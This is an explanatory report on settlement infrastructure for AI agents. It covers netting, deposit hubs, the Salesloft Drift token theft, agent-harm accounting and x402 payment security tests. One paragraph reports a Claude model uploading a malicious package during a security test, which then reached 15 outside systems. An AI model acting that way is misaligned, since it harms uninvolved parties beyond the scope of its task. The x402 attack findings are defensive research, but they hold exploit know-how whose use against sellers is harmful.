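A hub for agents would probably handle some types of debt and leave out others, which can make counterparty risk worse. *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?* (Duffie and Zhu, 2011) showed this for derivatives. Suppose one dealer stands to lose $100 million on credit default swaps (insurance-like contracts against a borrower's default) if a second dealer fails, and the second stands to lose $150 million on interest-rate swaps if the first fails. If they net the two exposures, the most either can lose from the other's failure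 is $50 million. If they move only the credit default swaps to a clearinghouse, that maximum rises to $150 million.

Clearing therefore creates new offsets among many dealers in one class of contract but removes existing offsets between pairs of dealers across classes. Duffie and Zhu (2009), in an earlier draft of the paper, work out which effect is larger. In their model, N dealers trade K classes of contract. Each dealer's exposure to each other dealer in each class is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, independently across classes and pairs of dealers. A negative amount means the other dealer has the exposure, so only positive amounts count as possible losses. The expected positive part of a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation s is s/√(2π).

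Without a clearinghouse, a dealer nets all K classes with each of the other N − 1 dealers. The sum of K independent exposures has standard deviation σ√K, so the dealer's total expected exposure is

(N − 1) × σ√K / √(2π)

If one class moves to a clearinghouse, the dealer nets only K − 1 classes with each of the others. It also has a single exposure to the clearinghouse, which is the sum of N − 1 independent amounts and so has standard deviation σ√(N − 1). The new total is

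(N − 1) × σ√(K − 1) / √(2π) + σ√(N − 1) / √(2π)

Clearing helps if the new total is smaller than the old one. After cancelling σ/√(2π) and dividing by N − 1, this means

√K − 1/√(N − 1) > √(K − 1)

Squaring both sides and subtracting K − 1 gives

N/(N − 1) > 2√K / √(N − 1)

which rearranges to

**K < N² / (4(N − 1))**

With two classes, clearing one of them reduces exposure only if at least 7 dealers take part. With four classes, at least 15 dealers must take part. For a large number of dealers, N, clearing one class reduces exposure only if there are fewer than roughly N/4 classes.

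The classes can differ in risk. If R is a dealer's expected exposure to another dealer in the cleared class divided by its expected exposure in all the other classes combined, clearing helps only if R > 2√(N − 1)/(N − 2). With 8 dealers, the cleared class must carry at least 88% as much exposure as all the others combined. With 26, the threshold drops to about 42%.

These results measure exposure before collateral. They treat a dollar owed by the clearinghouse as being as risky as a dollar owed by a dealer, and they don't account for one default causing another. Even a hub that passed the test would concentrate exposure. With 10 dealers and five classes, each dealer's expected exposure to the clearinghouse is 34% larger than its exposure to any single dealer was before.

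Suppose agent A owes agent B $100 in stablecoins, and B owes A $90 on a monthly invoice payable by bank transfer. If their deployers can net the debts, B risks only $10 if A fails. If a hub takes over only the stablecoin debt, the hub could lose $100 if A fails, and A could lose the whole $90 if B fails. The hub would have to collect margin against the $100, even though A owes only $10 net.

The formula implies that a hub with 1,000 deployers avoids this problem with up to 250 classes, but it assumes that all 1,000 deal with one another in every class and are equally likely to be on either side. *Does central clearing reduce counterparty risk in realistic financial networks?* extends the analysis to other network structures and finds intermediate cases in which clearing raises average exposure but makes it less variable. In those cases, a hub could still be worthwhile to a deployer that cared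 more about rare large losses than about average exposure.

Competing hubs would add to the problem. Duffie and Zhu found that clearing different classes of derivatives in separate clearinghouses always produces more exposure than clearing them all in one. Fleischman and Buchman give an example in which trader A owes $100 to one clearinghouse, which owes $100 to trader B. B owes $100 to a second clearinghouse, which owes $100 to A. Neither clearinghouse can see all four debts, so the traders need $200 between them to pay what they owe. Cycles would cancel all four debts at once, but only if both clearinghouses took part.

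### Circle Gateway and payment channels

The exposures in that theorem come from credit. If a buyer deposits money first, the seller runs much less risk of not being paid. The main reason to combine that buyer's payments is then to save on transaction fees, because a blockchain fee can easily exceed the price of a single data query.

Payment channels were an early solution. A buyer and a seller lock money on the blockchain and then exchange signed messages that update how much belongs to each. Only the final split goes on the blockchain. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, describes this general approach as settlement coordinated off the blockchain. But each channel serves only one pair, so an agent that might spend up to $1 at each of 20 services would have to open 20 channels and lock $20, even if it ended up spending $3. A payment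 hub lets the agent open one channel, but the hub must then lock its own money in a channel to every seller.

Circle Gateway avoids separate channels by keeping all the deposits in one contract. Circle's *How batched settlement works* describes five steps:

1. The buyer deposits USDC in the Gateway contract, which takes one blockchain transaction.
2. The buyer's agent asks a seller for something and receives a price, as in x402.
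3. The agent signs an authorization for the payment, which costs no fee.
4. The seller sends the authorization to Gateway, which checks the signature and locks the buyer's money. The seller then delivers without waiting for the blockchain.
5. Gateway periodically combines the authorizations, calculates each participant's net change and applies all the changes in one blockchain transaction.

All the payments in the batch share the fee for that transaction. Circle puts the smallest practical payment at $0.000001, compared with about one cent or more when each payment settles separately. These figures are the payment sizes that the fees make practical, not measurements of what users have saved.

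The calculation in step 5 runs in a trusted execution environment, which signs the result. The contract accepts a batch only with that signature. Circle says that it cannot forge a payment because each one also needs the agent's signature. But as Circle describes it, the contract checks who signed the batch without redoing the arithmetic, so users rely on the program in that environment to calculate correctly.

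Between steps 4 and 5, the seller has delivered but cannot yet spend the money. Circle offers "strong assurance" that the payment will be in a batch. Circle does not explain in its description of the process how the seller would collect if Circle stopped operating before then, or how users would withdraw without its help. The risk is probably tolerable for payments of a fraction of a cent, but a popular seller could have many of them waiting.

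### Bajillion

Bajillion has explicit rules for a dishonest or absent operator. O'Grady and Policharla (2026) designed it for agents that exist only long enough to complete a job and cannot come back to dispute a charge. Sellers are permanent services, so they are responsible for checking for mistakes.

Buyers again deposit money in a contract. In each period, called an epoch, the buyer signs a running total for every seller it pays. If it buys three items from one seller at $0.001 each, it signs totals of $0.001, $0.002 and $0.003. The operator checks that the buyer has enough money and countersigns. The buyer passes the countersigned total as a receipt to the seller, who can then deliver.

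At the end of the epoch, the operator submits the final totals. A committee of validators checks the buyers' signatures and the resulting balances before the contract accepts them. In a committee of five, three members would have to sign, so two dishonest members could not approve a result on their own. Once the balances are on the blockchain, they are final and users can withdraw them.

O'Grady and Policharla prove that, as long as the validity check works, a dishonest operator cannot redirect a payment or take more from a buyer than the buyer authorized. The operator can still leave out a payment that it has countersigned. The seller can prove the omission with its receipt, and Bajillion then shuts down. Everyone gets back their balance from the last completed epoch, plus any deposits that had not yet been added.

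The seller does not get the missing payment. If the operator disappears when a seller has a final balance of $500 and receipts for another $40, the seller can withdraw the $500, but the $40 stays with the buyers, even if they have already received their data. O'Grady and Policharla suggest that sellers decide how much they are willing to lose and wait for the end of the epoch before delivering more. An operator could also set up an insurance fund, although the protocol does not require one.

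Running totals keep the settlement small. A million agents that each bought from ten services would produce ten million entries, whether they made ten million purchases or ten billion. NOCUST, an earlier design, recorded every payment separately, and its operator had to update each seller's running total before it could approve the next payment. In Bajillion, the operator needs only the buyer's account to approve a payment, so different computers can handle different buyers even when they all pay the same seller.

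### AgentBank

Circle and Bajillion keep every deposited dollar in reserve. AgentBank, like an ordinary bank, invests some of the money and relies on depositors not needing all of it at once. In *AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026), a deployer deposits money in a smart contract and lets its agents spend it within set limits. Several agents can draw on the same balance. When one customer pays another, the contract reduces one balance and increases the other without moving any tokens. Payments to outsiders come from a reserve and wait in a queue if the reserve is too small.

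Xiang and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents, ten per owner, with half of their payments going to other customers. AgentBank needed 52 to 77% less idle money than separate wallets to cover payments on 99% of days. Most of the saving came from pooling. An agent that usually spends $5 a day but occasionally needs $50 must keep $50 in its own wallet. A thousand such agents sharing a pool need less than $50 each, because their expensive days rarely coincide.

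Payments between customers contributed less than pooling did. Pooling across all owners gave a reduction of 32 to 76%. Keeping payments inside the bank added 2 to 21 percentage points if recipients withdrew a fifth of their balance each day, and 1 to 9 points if they withdrew everything immediately. A simpler arrangement, in which each owner's ten agents share one account, already gave a reduction of 23 to 46%.

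Pooling also works less well when agents are busy at the same time. When demand was uncorrelated, 1,000 agents could share a reserve 22% as large as their separate wallets combined, but they needed 88% when the correlation was 0.5. Demand among agents built on similar models and reacting to the same news might well be closer to the correlated case.

Xiang and colleagues also used a prototype to measure fees in gas, the unit in which the blockchain charges for computation. In batches of 50, a payment between customers used 14% less gas than the kind of transfer x402 uses, and a payment to an outsider used about 10% more.

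The operator cannot alter customers' balances, but it decides how much money to invest and when to recall it. If the operator vanished, payments could continue until the reserve ran out, and anyone could trigger the queue's processing, but someone would still have to recall the investments. A payment that stays in the queue past its deadline returns to the buyer, so a seller that has already delivered would go unpaid here as well.

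Investments can also freeze when the operator is doing its job. After an attack on the crypto project KelpDAO on April 18, 2026, the money available for withdrawal from a large USDC lending market fell from $534 million to less than $25,000 and stayed there for days. Xiang and colleagues replayed this episode with customers trying to withdraw 10% of their deposits. Agents that had put all their money in the lending market failed to make 6.5% of their payments by value. AgentBank failed to make 0.4% with a 10% reserve and made every payment with a 15% reserve. When customers tried to withdraw 25%, AgentBank needed a 30% reserve to make every payment.

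If its investments lose value, AgentBank reduces every outside payment by the same percentage. If its assets are worth 95% of what it owes, a seller due $100 receives $95. Paying early claims in full would leave less for everyone else. After paying half the claims in full, AgentBank could pay only 90% of each remaining claim, and after paying nine tenths in full, only 50%.

The contract has to apply the reduction automatically, because agents can withdraw quickly. In a simulation, automated depositors with a median reaction time of one minute emptied the reserve within 27 seconds of a loss becoming public. Human owners with a median reaction time of six hours took 2.6 hours. Even an automatic rule works only once the loss appears in the values reported to the contract. When a 5% loss took 30 minutes to appear, human owners recovered 90.2% instead of 95%.

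### Netting without credit

Advance deposits increase the amount of money A, B and C must provide. Suppose they make all their payments in one Bajillion epoch. Under Bajillion's standard rule, agents cannot spend money they receive during an epoch until the next one, so A must deposit $100, B $80 and C $90. They must provide $270 in total, although the net change at the end is still only $20. Circle Gateway has the same effect between batches, because a seller's incoming money becomes available only after settlement.

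In AgentBank, B can spend A's payment immediately. If the agents pay in the order listed, A deposits $100, B nothing and C $10, for a total of $110. A Bajillion operator may also choose to count incoming payments, which would give the same result. To get by with $20, the agents would need to owe each other money until the end of the period, and somebody would have to bear the risk that one of them failed.

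Shorter epochs let B reuse its money sooner, but they also leave fewer payments to offset each other.

### Payments that mostly run one way

Netting also needs payments in both directions, and agents may make few payments that offset each other. O'Grady and Policharla expect millions of agents to pay thousands of service providers, often about $0.001 at a time. If buyers never sell and providers never buy, every buyer's net position equals what it owes. Combining two thousand $0.001 purchases from the same seller into one $2 transfer can save a great deal in fees, but the buyer still pays the full $2. A running total between buyer and seller would work as well as multilateral netting.

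The available payment data support this. According to Xiang and colleagues, x402 handled 136.7 million payments on the Base blockchain in 280 days. The largest recipient received 23% of them, and the top three received more than half. Recipients rarely paid anyone, and the network had a reciprocity coefficient of 0.025. By comparison, in the Romanian invoice network of 2021, a third of the links between firms had a debt in the other direction too. The two measures may be calculated differently, but the difference is large.

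The x402 figures are weak evidence about real demand, because so much of the traffic ran between linked wallets. They also come from a market where agents mainly buy simple services. An agent coordinating a project might receive $10 from its client and pay $8 to specialists, and a hub could reduce that to a single receipt of $2. Providers also buy from each other, as when a data company uses a model provider's service and the model provider pays for the company's data. These debts would be fewer and larger than the agents' own purchases, and the two companies could net them bilaterally on a monthly invoice.

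## The Salesloft Drift data theft: exposures that cannot be netted

Netting reduces what A, B and C pay one another because every payment is in dollars and each agent both owes money and is owed it. B's promise to delete A's customer records can't be netted this way, because it isn't a dollar amount and nobody owes B the same thing. Such promises are common, because agents often need other people's data, or access to their systems, to do their work. In August 2025, intruders used access that hundreds of companies had given to one AI agent, and the companies' losses could not offset one another.

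The agent was Drift, which companies put on their websites to chat with visitors and pass promising ones to their sales staff. Drift connected to these companies' other systems, especially Salesforce, a service for storing customer records and support correspondence. Each connection depended on a token, a digital key that lets one program into another without a password. Anyone who obtains a token can usually use it.

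### What the intruders took

Salesloft, the company that sells Drift, hired outside investigators and published their findings. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, intruders entered one of Salesloft's accounts between March and June 2025, later reached Drift's own systems, and took the tokens for Drift customers' connections. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the theft, reports that the intruders began copying data from customers' Salesforce accounts by August 8 and continued until at least August 18. They then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other services.

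On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's active tokens. Eight days later, Google warned that the theft went beyond Salesforce, after finding that someone had read email in a very small number of accounts connected to Drift. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the intruders held valid tokens for services including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI, and that companies were racing to cancel them. Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5 and restored it on September 16. Nothing in these reports suggests that the chat agent itself misbehaved.

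Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 organizations the theft might have affected. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that it affected them (The Hacker News, 2025). The gap is hard to interpret because some companies may have lost data without announcing it and others may have lost nothing.

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) described its own losses in detail. An intruder entered its Salesforce account on August 12, explored it over several days, and on August 17 copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare learned of this on August 23. The text contained customers' contact details and anything they had written to support staff, sometimes including passwords or keys. Cloudflare searched the text, found 104 keys to its own services, and replaced them all, though it saw no sign that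 anyone had misused them.

Other customers were affected in different ways. Elastic, a software company, found one exposed email account and no effect on its Salesforce data. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, found that the intrusion had reached only its Salesforce customer database. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, disconnected Drift, hired a forensic firm, and began checking which of its own suppliers used Drift.

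Stolen access can also lead to further thefts. On August 9, three days before the intruder entered Cloudflare's account, someone tested a key that Cloudflare had issued to one of its customers. Cloudflare does not know where the key came from but suggests that it may have come from another Drift customer. In November, a breach at Gainsight, whose software tracks companies' dealings with their customers, potentially affected more than 200 Salesforce accounts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gainsight breach compromises major tech firms' Salesforce instances* (2025). Gainsight had earlier confirmed that it was a victim of the Drift theft, and a security executive quoted in Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025) blamed that theft for the Gainsight breach.

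### Why the losses did not cancel

The legal form of bilateral netting is set-off, which the US Justice Department describes as a creditor's right to deduct what it owes a party from what that party owes it. The US Bankruptcy Code (GovInfo) preserves a creditor's right to offset "a mutual debt". Mutuality is also essential in English insolvency law (Collaço Moraes, 2014, *Insolvency set-off*).

The theft exposed Cloudflare's support correspondence and an Elastic email account, but it left neither company with a debt to the other that could be set off. Any claims they had were against Salesloft, and claims against the same debtor add up. Suppose three customers established claims of $1 million, $2 million and $3 million. Each customer's net position would equal its claim, and Salesloft would owe $6 million with or without netting.

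A customer could offset its claim against its own unpaid bills. If it owed Salesloft $30,000 in fees and had an agreed claim of $200,000, it could withhold the fees and claim the remaining $170,000. But the debts must be between the same two parties. In the Cook Inlet Energy case, summarized in ABI's *§ 553(a)*, a bankruptcy court in 2017 refused to let the State of Alaska reduce its debt to a bankrupt company by the amount a second company owed the state. A deployer that runs its buying agents through one subsidiary and its selling agents through another could have the same problem.

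Novation would solve this problem for a hub's members, but their losses would still lack a common unit. Even if a hub took over Salesloft's duty to keep data secret, somebody would have to put a sum of money on Cloudflare's lost correspondence and on Elastic's exposed email account before the two losses could be compared.

Even if two companies owed each other agreed sums, netting would cancel the debts but not undo the harm. Suppose each holds records on 10,000 of the other's customers, and both leak them. If each owes the other $500,000, neither has to pay, but the records of 20,000 people are still public.

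### Why agent harm has no counterpart to capital

A clearinghouse collects margin and default fund contributions to cover losses it can't offset. Banks hold capital, their own money, for a similar reason. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that no such buffer exists for the harm agents do. Both work for the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper gives their own views and they call it preliminary.

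They begin with the formula banks use for loans:

expected loss = probability of default × share of the loan lost × amount outstanding

If a borrower has a 2% chance of defaulting on $1 million and the bank would lose 40% of the loan, the expected loss is $8,000. The bank builds this into its prices and provisions, and holds capital against much larger losses. Nagaraj and Lee's version for agents is

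expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

Reach is how much the agent can affect, such as the number of records it can open. Severity depends on the size of the harm and on how much of it somebody can undo:

severity = size × (1 − ψ), where ψ = chance of detecting the harm in time × chance of repairing it once detected

If the chance of detection is 90% and the chance of repair after detection is 50%, ψ is 0.45 and severity is 55% of the original harm. These factors can worsen together, because an attacker who makes an agent act harmfully may also hide the evidence and widen the agent's access. The Drift intruder tried to hide the evidence by deleting the record of its copying job at Cloudflare, but enough logs survived to reconstruct the theft.

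For a bank, capital works because it is in the same unit as the loss. If X is an uncertain loss, m is the money held against it, and ρ measures the remaining risk, then

ρ(X − m) = ρ(X) − m

so each dollar of capital removes exactly one dollar of risk.

The harms an AI agent can cause have no common unit. In one session, an agent might leak a password, send money to the wrong account and break a regulation. Nagaraj and Lee argue that no defensible exchange rate converts these into one another, and that a fixed rate would only hide a value judgment, so they keep a separate total for each kind of harm.

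Agent harm also has no buffer that offsets it one for one. A deployer can instead use containment, which means human review, limits on what an agent may open, ways to undo its actions, and switches to stop it. A deployer can't use spare review capacity to undo damage, and the effect of each measure is uncertain. Review misses some harmful actions, and a stop switch helps only if someone uses it in time.

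Finally, some agent harm lacks **reversibility**. Nobody can make a copied dataset secret again. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a buffer has nothing to absorb in such cases, and that the only remedy is to make the action impossible beforehand.

A hub can net exposures only if they are mutual debts in a common unit, and the Drift customers had neither mutual debts nor a common unit. Compensation doesn't require mutual debts, because one side can simply pay the other. It fails to the extent that the harm is irreversible, meaning that money can't replace what the victim lost. But an irreversible action doesn't always cause irreversible harm. One of Nagaraj and Lee's examples of an irreversible action is a payment that nobody can claw back, and an equal sum from somebody else would fully make up for that loss.

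Nagaraj and Lee also give a proof about irreversible actions. Let θ be the smallest loss that counts as a catastrophe and p its probability in the worst attack considered. However much a deployer spends on detection and repair, its average loss in the worst 1% of cases is at least

θ × min(1, p/0.01)

In the example, θ is $50,000 and p is about 0.59%, so catastrophes make up about 59% of the worst cases, and the average loss across all the worst cases is at least $29,700. The simulated average is higher, at $147,979, because most catastrophes cost more than the minimum. The deployer's limit is $2,500. All of these numbers are illustrative.

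The proof assumes that review cannot stop the catastrophic action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that this depends on how the system is built, and that the bound shrinks in proportion to the share of such actions that review blocks. In the example, review would have to block about 98.3% of them to bring the simulated average under the limit. The losses are in dollars, so a firm with enough money could pay for them. The proof therefore shows that some controls cannot replace prevention, but not that money couldn't cover the loss. That depends on whether some of the harms are ones that money cannot undo.

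### Which exposures can be netted, compensated or only prevented

A hub can net only agreed sums of money, such as fees, refunds, and damages that both sides accept or a court has fixed. None of the harms in the table starts as such a sum. Money can compensate for part of most of them, but the rest can only be prevented.

| Harm | Money can make good afterwards | Only prevention can deal with |
|---|---|---|
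| Leaked data | The cost of investigating, replacing keys and losing business | The loss of secrecy |
| Misused access | Stolen funds and repairs | Copies made before anyone cancels the access |
| Corrupted records | The cost of restoring a clean copy | Records with no clean copy |
| Bad advice already acted on | Financial losses that the victim can trace to the advice | Injury and other personal harm |
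| Harm to outsiders | Losses that outsiders discover and can prove | Losses that nobody discovers or traces |

With **leaked data**, the division depends on what the data contained. Cloudflare could replace its 104 stolen keys, since a key is harmless once it no longer works, but it could not replace its customers' names, phone numbers and descriptions of their technical problems.

When access is misused, how soon it is cancelled matters most. Cancelling Drift's tokens on August 20 protected whatever the intruders had not yet reached, but they had copied Cloudflare's support cases three days earlier. A hub that held a large deposit from every software supplier could still cancel access too late to prevent the copying.

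**Corrupted records** can sometimes be restored. For reversible harm like this, Nagaraj and Lee allow a form of netting in which a deployer subtracts the damage its controls could prevent or undo from the damage its agents could do. If an agent could corrupt 600 records during an attack and backups could restore 400 of them in time, the remaining exposure is 200 records. The subtraction applies only within one kind of harm, so spare backups do not offset leaked passwords. It also sets an agent's harm against the deployer's controls, not against what another agent owes. For irreversible harm, Nagaraj and Lee instead limit the probability that the harm occurs.

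**Bad advice** usually causes financial losses, which money can in principle compensate for. If an agent wrongly tells a firm to sell 1,000 shares at $40 and they rise to $50, the firm misses out on $10,000. It is harder to show that the firm would otherwise have kept the shares. If an agent wrongly tells a patient to stop taking a medicine, money may be a poor substitute for what the patient loses.

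### Parties outside the hub

Cloudflare's customers were not parties to its contract with Salesloft, but the stolen text included their messages. They learned of this from Cloudflare's notices on September 2, sixteen days after the theft. Outsiders to a hub would be in a similar position. They would not have signed its rulebook or posted collateral, and they would have no claim on its money unless the rules said otherwise.

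In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported that one of its Claude models had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a security test, and that 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that one of these systems belonged to a security company the model had never targeted, and that the two affected organizations Anthropic had reached by late July had not noticed the intrusions.

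Netting between members can leave outsiders worse off. Suppose B leaks A's customer records and B's deployer goes bankrupt. Its only asset is the $100 that A's deployer still owes it for data. A's deployer has an agreed claim of $100 over the leak, and the people in the records have claims of $900.

| | A's deployer recovers | The people in the records recover |
|---|---|---|
| Without set-off | $10 | $90 |
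| With set-off | $100 | $0 |

Without set-off, A's deployer pays in its $100 and everyone recovers 10% of their claims, but with set-off it keeps the $100 and leaves nothing for anyone else. A hub that paid its members first from B's collateral would have much the same effect.

A hub could reserve part of each member's collateral to compensate outsiders, or require members to insure against harming them, much as many countries require drivers to carry liability insurance. Either measure would help people who know that an agent harmed them and can show which one. The hub would also need a way to hear outsiders' claims, because they would not be party to its dispute procedures.

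### Courts and insurers

Courts and insurers routinely put prices on these harms, which counts against the claim that agent harm has no common unit. A court can order a company to pay for a leak, and two companies can agree beforehand on what a leak would cost. Setting these sums involves value judgments, but making such judgments openly is a large part of a court's work. Salesloft lists cyber insurance on its trust page. Nagaraj and Lee accept that a firm can budget for expected harm, but they object to relying on a buffer for harm beyond that.

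Once the amount of a claim is fixed, it can be netted too. If a court awards A $60 over a leak by B, A can deduct that from the $100 it owes B and pay $40. A may not always have to wait for the award. *Who owes whom what?*, a guide to Hong Kong law by the law firm Hill Dickinson, explains that set-off ordinarily requires claims fixed in amount, but that a court can allow it for closely connected claims whose amounts are not yet fixed. A's debt for the data and its complaint about the records come from the same deal, so they might qualify.

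A hub would still find these prices hard to use. It needs to know today how much collateral to collect from B, but a court decides long after the harm, on the facts of one case. A schedule of fixed payments, such as $5 for each leaked record, would be faster. But the payment would be the same for a public business address as for a medical history, unless the hub made finer distinctions.

Insurers also depend on losses happening at different times. Suppose 700 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million this year. If the risks are independent, an insurer can expect about seven losses and will rarely see more than 15. If all 700 depend on the same supplier, there could instead be a 1% chance of 700 losses at once. Expected losses are $7 million in both cases, but in the second the insurer needs $700 million to pay every claim. Agents built on the same model can create the same problem.

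Where these obstacles are manageable, courts and insurers can still provide compensation and, between parties that owe each other money, some netting, but they cannot reverse the harm. A payment to Cloudflare would cover some of its costs, but whoever copied the support cases would still have them.

### B's promise to delete A's records

A cannot net B's promise to delete the records against the $100 A owes for data, because the promise is not a sum of money. Suppose their deployers agree that B's deployer will owe $30 if B fails to delete the records. If A can prove the failure, A can pay $70 instead of $100. The $30 is then an ordinary debt, and a hub could include it with the other payments.

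Proof is difficult because A has to show that data still exists on computers it does not control. Like many companies, Salesloft says on its trust page that it deletes customer data on request, but customers largely have to take its word for it. RAILS could accept a log from B's storage provider as evidence, but the log could show only that B deleted a particular file, not that B had no other copy.

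B could also keep its promise without protecting A's customers. If an intruder copies the records on Monday and B deletes them on Tuesday, as agreed, the deletion comes too late to keep them secret. B may, however, have broken a separate duty to keep the records secure.

A therefore has more control over the risk before it sends the records than afterwards. It could remove the names, send only the fields B needs, or have B run its program on A's computers and take away only the results. If B needs access to a database, A could limit that access and let it expire when the job ends. After the Drift theft, Cloudflare recommended giving outside applications the minimum access they need, and began replacing its own connection keys every week. A hub could make similar limits a condition of trading. If B needs only 500 records with the names removed, a rule against sending it 50,000 complete ones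 would protect A's customers even if B broke its promise and its deployer couldn't pay.

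## x402 and A402: exchanging work for payment at the same moment

Limiting which records it sends to B does not help A get the data it is buying. If A pays first, B can keep the money and send nothing, and if B sends the data first, A can keep it without paying. Banks that trade currencies face the same problem, and the failure of one bank in 1974 showed how much the others could lose.

### Herstatt Bank and delivery versus payment

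On June 26, 1974, several banks paid Deutsche marks to Herstatt Bank of Cologne and expected dollars from it in New York later that day. German regulators closed Herstatt at 4:30 p.m., after Germany's payment system had shut, when it was 10:30 a.m. in New York. The New York bank that handled Herstatt's dollar account stopped all outgoing payments from it, so the other banks did not receive their dollars. They stood to lose the full amount they had paid, not just the change in the exchange rate.

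The remedy is **delivery versus payment**, in which delivery happens if and only if payment happens. A securities depository, for example, moves a bond to the buyer only when the buyer's money moves to the seller. CLS Bank has used a similar arrangement for currency trades since 2002, settling both payments together or not at all.

Exchanging work for payment at the same moment is a form of **atomic settlement**, in which either all linked transfers happen or none does. This is easy for two tokens on the same blockchain, because one system records who owns both. But a file, a login or a piece of code is delivered outside the blockchain, which has no record of whether it arrived.

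### Why two strangers need a third party

The cryptographer N. Asokan defined an exchange as fair in 1998 if, at the end, either each side has the item it expected or neither has learned anything more about the other's item. Pagnia and Gärtner proved in 1999 that two parties cannot guarantee this without a third party. *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money* (2022) calls their result a foundational truth, and *Formalizing Cost Fairness for Two-Party Exchange Protocols using Game Theory* (2022) starts from it to study exchanges on blockchains.

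Suppose A and B send each other messages, one at a time, to swap a digital payment for a file.

1. At the start, neither has what it needs to obtain the other's item. At the end, both do.
2. Some message must therefore be the first to give one of them everything it needs.
3. A message gives information only to its receiver, so the same message cannot also complete the exchange for its sender.
4. The receiver can now stop replying, and the sender has no way to make it continue.

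Adding more messages only moves the point at which one side can stop. Splitting the exchange into small pieces does reduce the loss. If A pays separately for each of 1,000 records, B can cheat it out of the payment for only one. But a single answer may not divide into useful pieces.

A third party can collect both items and then swap them. *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (2024) describes this as foolproof but very costly, because the third party takes part in every exchange. In the cheaper, "optimistic" version, the two sides deal directly and call the third party only if something fails to arrive. The third party must then be able to make the side that failed to deliver comply. According to *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money*, secure hardware inside a device can act as the third party by proxy, in place of a person or institution.

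### An x402 payment, message by message

x402 has a third party, called a facilitator, but it handles only the money. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, set out the sequence. Suppose A wants a weather report that B sells for a tenth of a cent.

1. A requests the report. B's server replies with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", and its terms: the amount, the token, the blockchain and the address to pay.
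2. A signs an authorization to move $0.001 from its wallet to B's, and repeats the request with the authorization attached. The authorization has an expiry time and a nonce, a number that works only once.
3. B's server forwards the authorization to the facilitator, which checks the signature, the terms and A's balance.
4. B prepares the report.
5. B asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator submits the authorization to the blockchain, pays the transaction fee and tells B the outcome.
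6. B sends A the report.

Step 3 resembles a card approval, except that an x402 facilitator only checks the payment, while a card issuer also sets the money aside and guarantees the shop a period in which to collect it. Before step 5, A could spend the money elsewhere or the authorization could expire, leaving B unpaid for its work. After step 5, A bears the risk and has no equivalent of a card dispute if the report never comes.

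### Counting x402 payments

Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base from September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026. The payments were worth $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each. Solana, where x402 payments are harder to identify, added at most 49.5 million, worth $9.0 million.

The number of payments is a poor measure of trade because almost anyone can inflate it. Facilitators pay the transaction fees, which totaled only about $356,000 for all the Base payments, and the blockchain doesn't show who controls a wallet. Ling and colleagues therefore traced where wallets got their money and where it went. They classified 21% of the payments as fictitious because a wallet paid itself or the money never left a closed group. Another 64% were between wallets that showed signs of a link, such as a shared source of funds. Some of these may be genuine, since a platform that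 funds its customers' wallets would produce the same signs.

The value of genuine trade could be anywhere between $187,861, the amount that demonstrably reached a service listed in x402's main catalogue, and $20.3 million. The catalogue also exaggerates supply. Its 25,163 Base listings pointed to 811 recipients, of which only 249 had ever earned as much as $10. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monthly number of payments peaked in late 2025 and then fell.

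### What the security tests found

Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators that together handled 99% of x402 transactions. They sent each one faulty payments, including expired, altered and reused authorizations and some from wallets without enough money, and checked its behavior against eight rules. One rule is that a facilitator must not report a payment as settled until it is on the blockchain. All 15 broke at least one rule, and the 49 violations led to 31 vulnerabilities. The researchers carried out only a minority of the possible attacks, because full attacks would have harmed real sellers or drained facilitators' funds in the other cases. For those, they inferred a high risk from the faults.

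Faults at 12 of the 15 facilitators could let a buyer get a service free. In one case that Wang and colleagues confirmed, the facilitator approved payments from a wallet without enough money and then reported them as settled. Nine facilitators accepted wallets that are programs, with approval rules that the owner writes. A dishonest buyer could write a rule that approves the payment at step 3 and rejects it at step 5. Whether the seller then loses anything depends on its own software. A version of the official kit from Coinbase, which created x402, delivered the result as soon as step 3 succeeded.

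One payment could also buy several deliveries. In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) sent 1,000 copies of one payment to a live test service simultaneously. In their most successful round, they received 248 responses and paid once, because the service delivered before the blockchain rejected the duplicates. Coinbase's facilitator did better in a smaller test, reported in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, where 20 simultaneous requests produced a second delivery in 3 of 50 rounds.

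The same study found that none of four official Coinbase kits reliably tied a payment to the item the buyer had agreed to buy. In all 100 trials, a payment for one item unlocked another item with the same price. The seller still received the full price, but a buyer could use this to get something that was sold out or restricted.

Losses were larger when the price depended on the length of an AI model's answer. The researchers authorized a service to take up to one cent and sent it 50 requests at once. Each request passed the check, because none of the others had yet used up the cent. The service delivered answers worth 4.7 cents and collected about a tenth of a cent.

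Buyers could pay and receive nothing even when the seller was honest. Anyone who reads the authorization on its way to the seller, such as the operator of a web proxy, can submit it to the blockchain first. The money still reaches the seller, but the seller's later attempt to collect it fails, so its server refuses the buyer's request. Li, Wang and Wang confirmed this on a live service with test money. The attacker gains nothing directly, so sabotage is a more likely motive than theft.

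Facilitators could also lose money. One of the busiest would execute a blockchain instruction that a buyer had hidden in a wallet signature, even one that transferred the facilitator's own funds.

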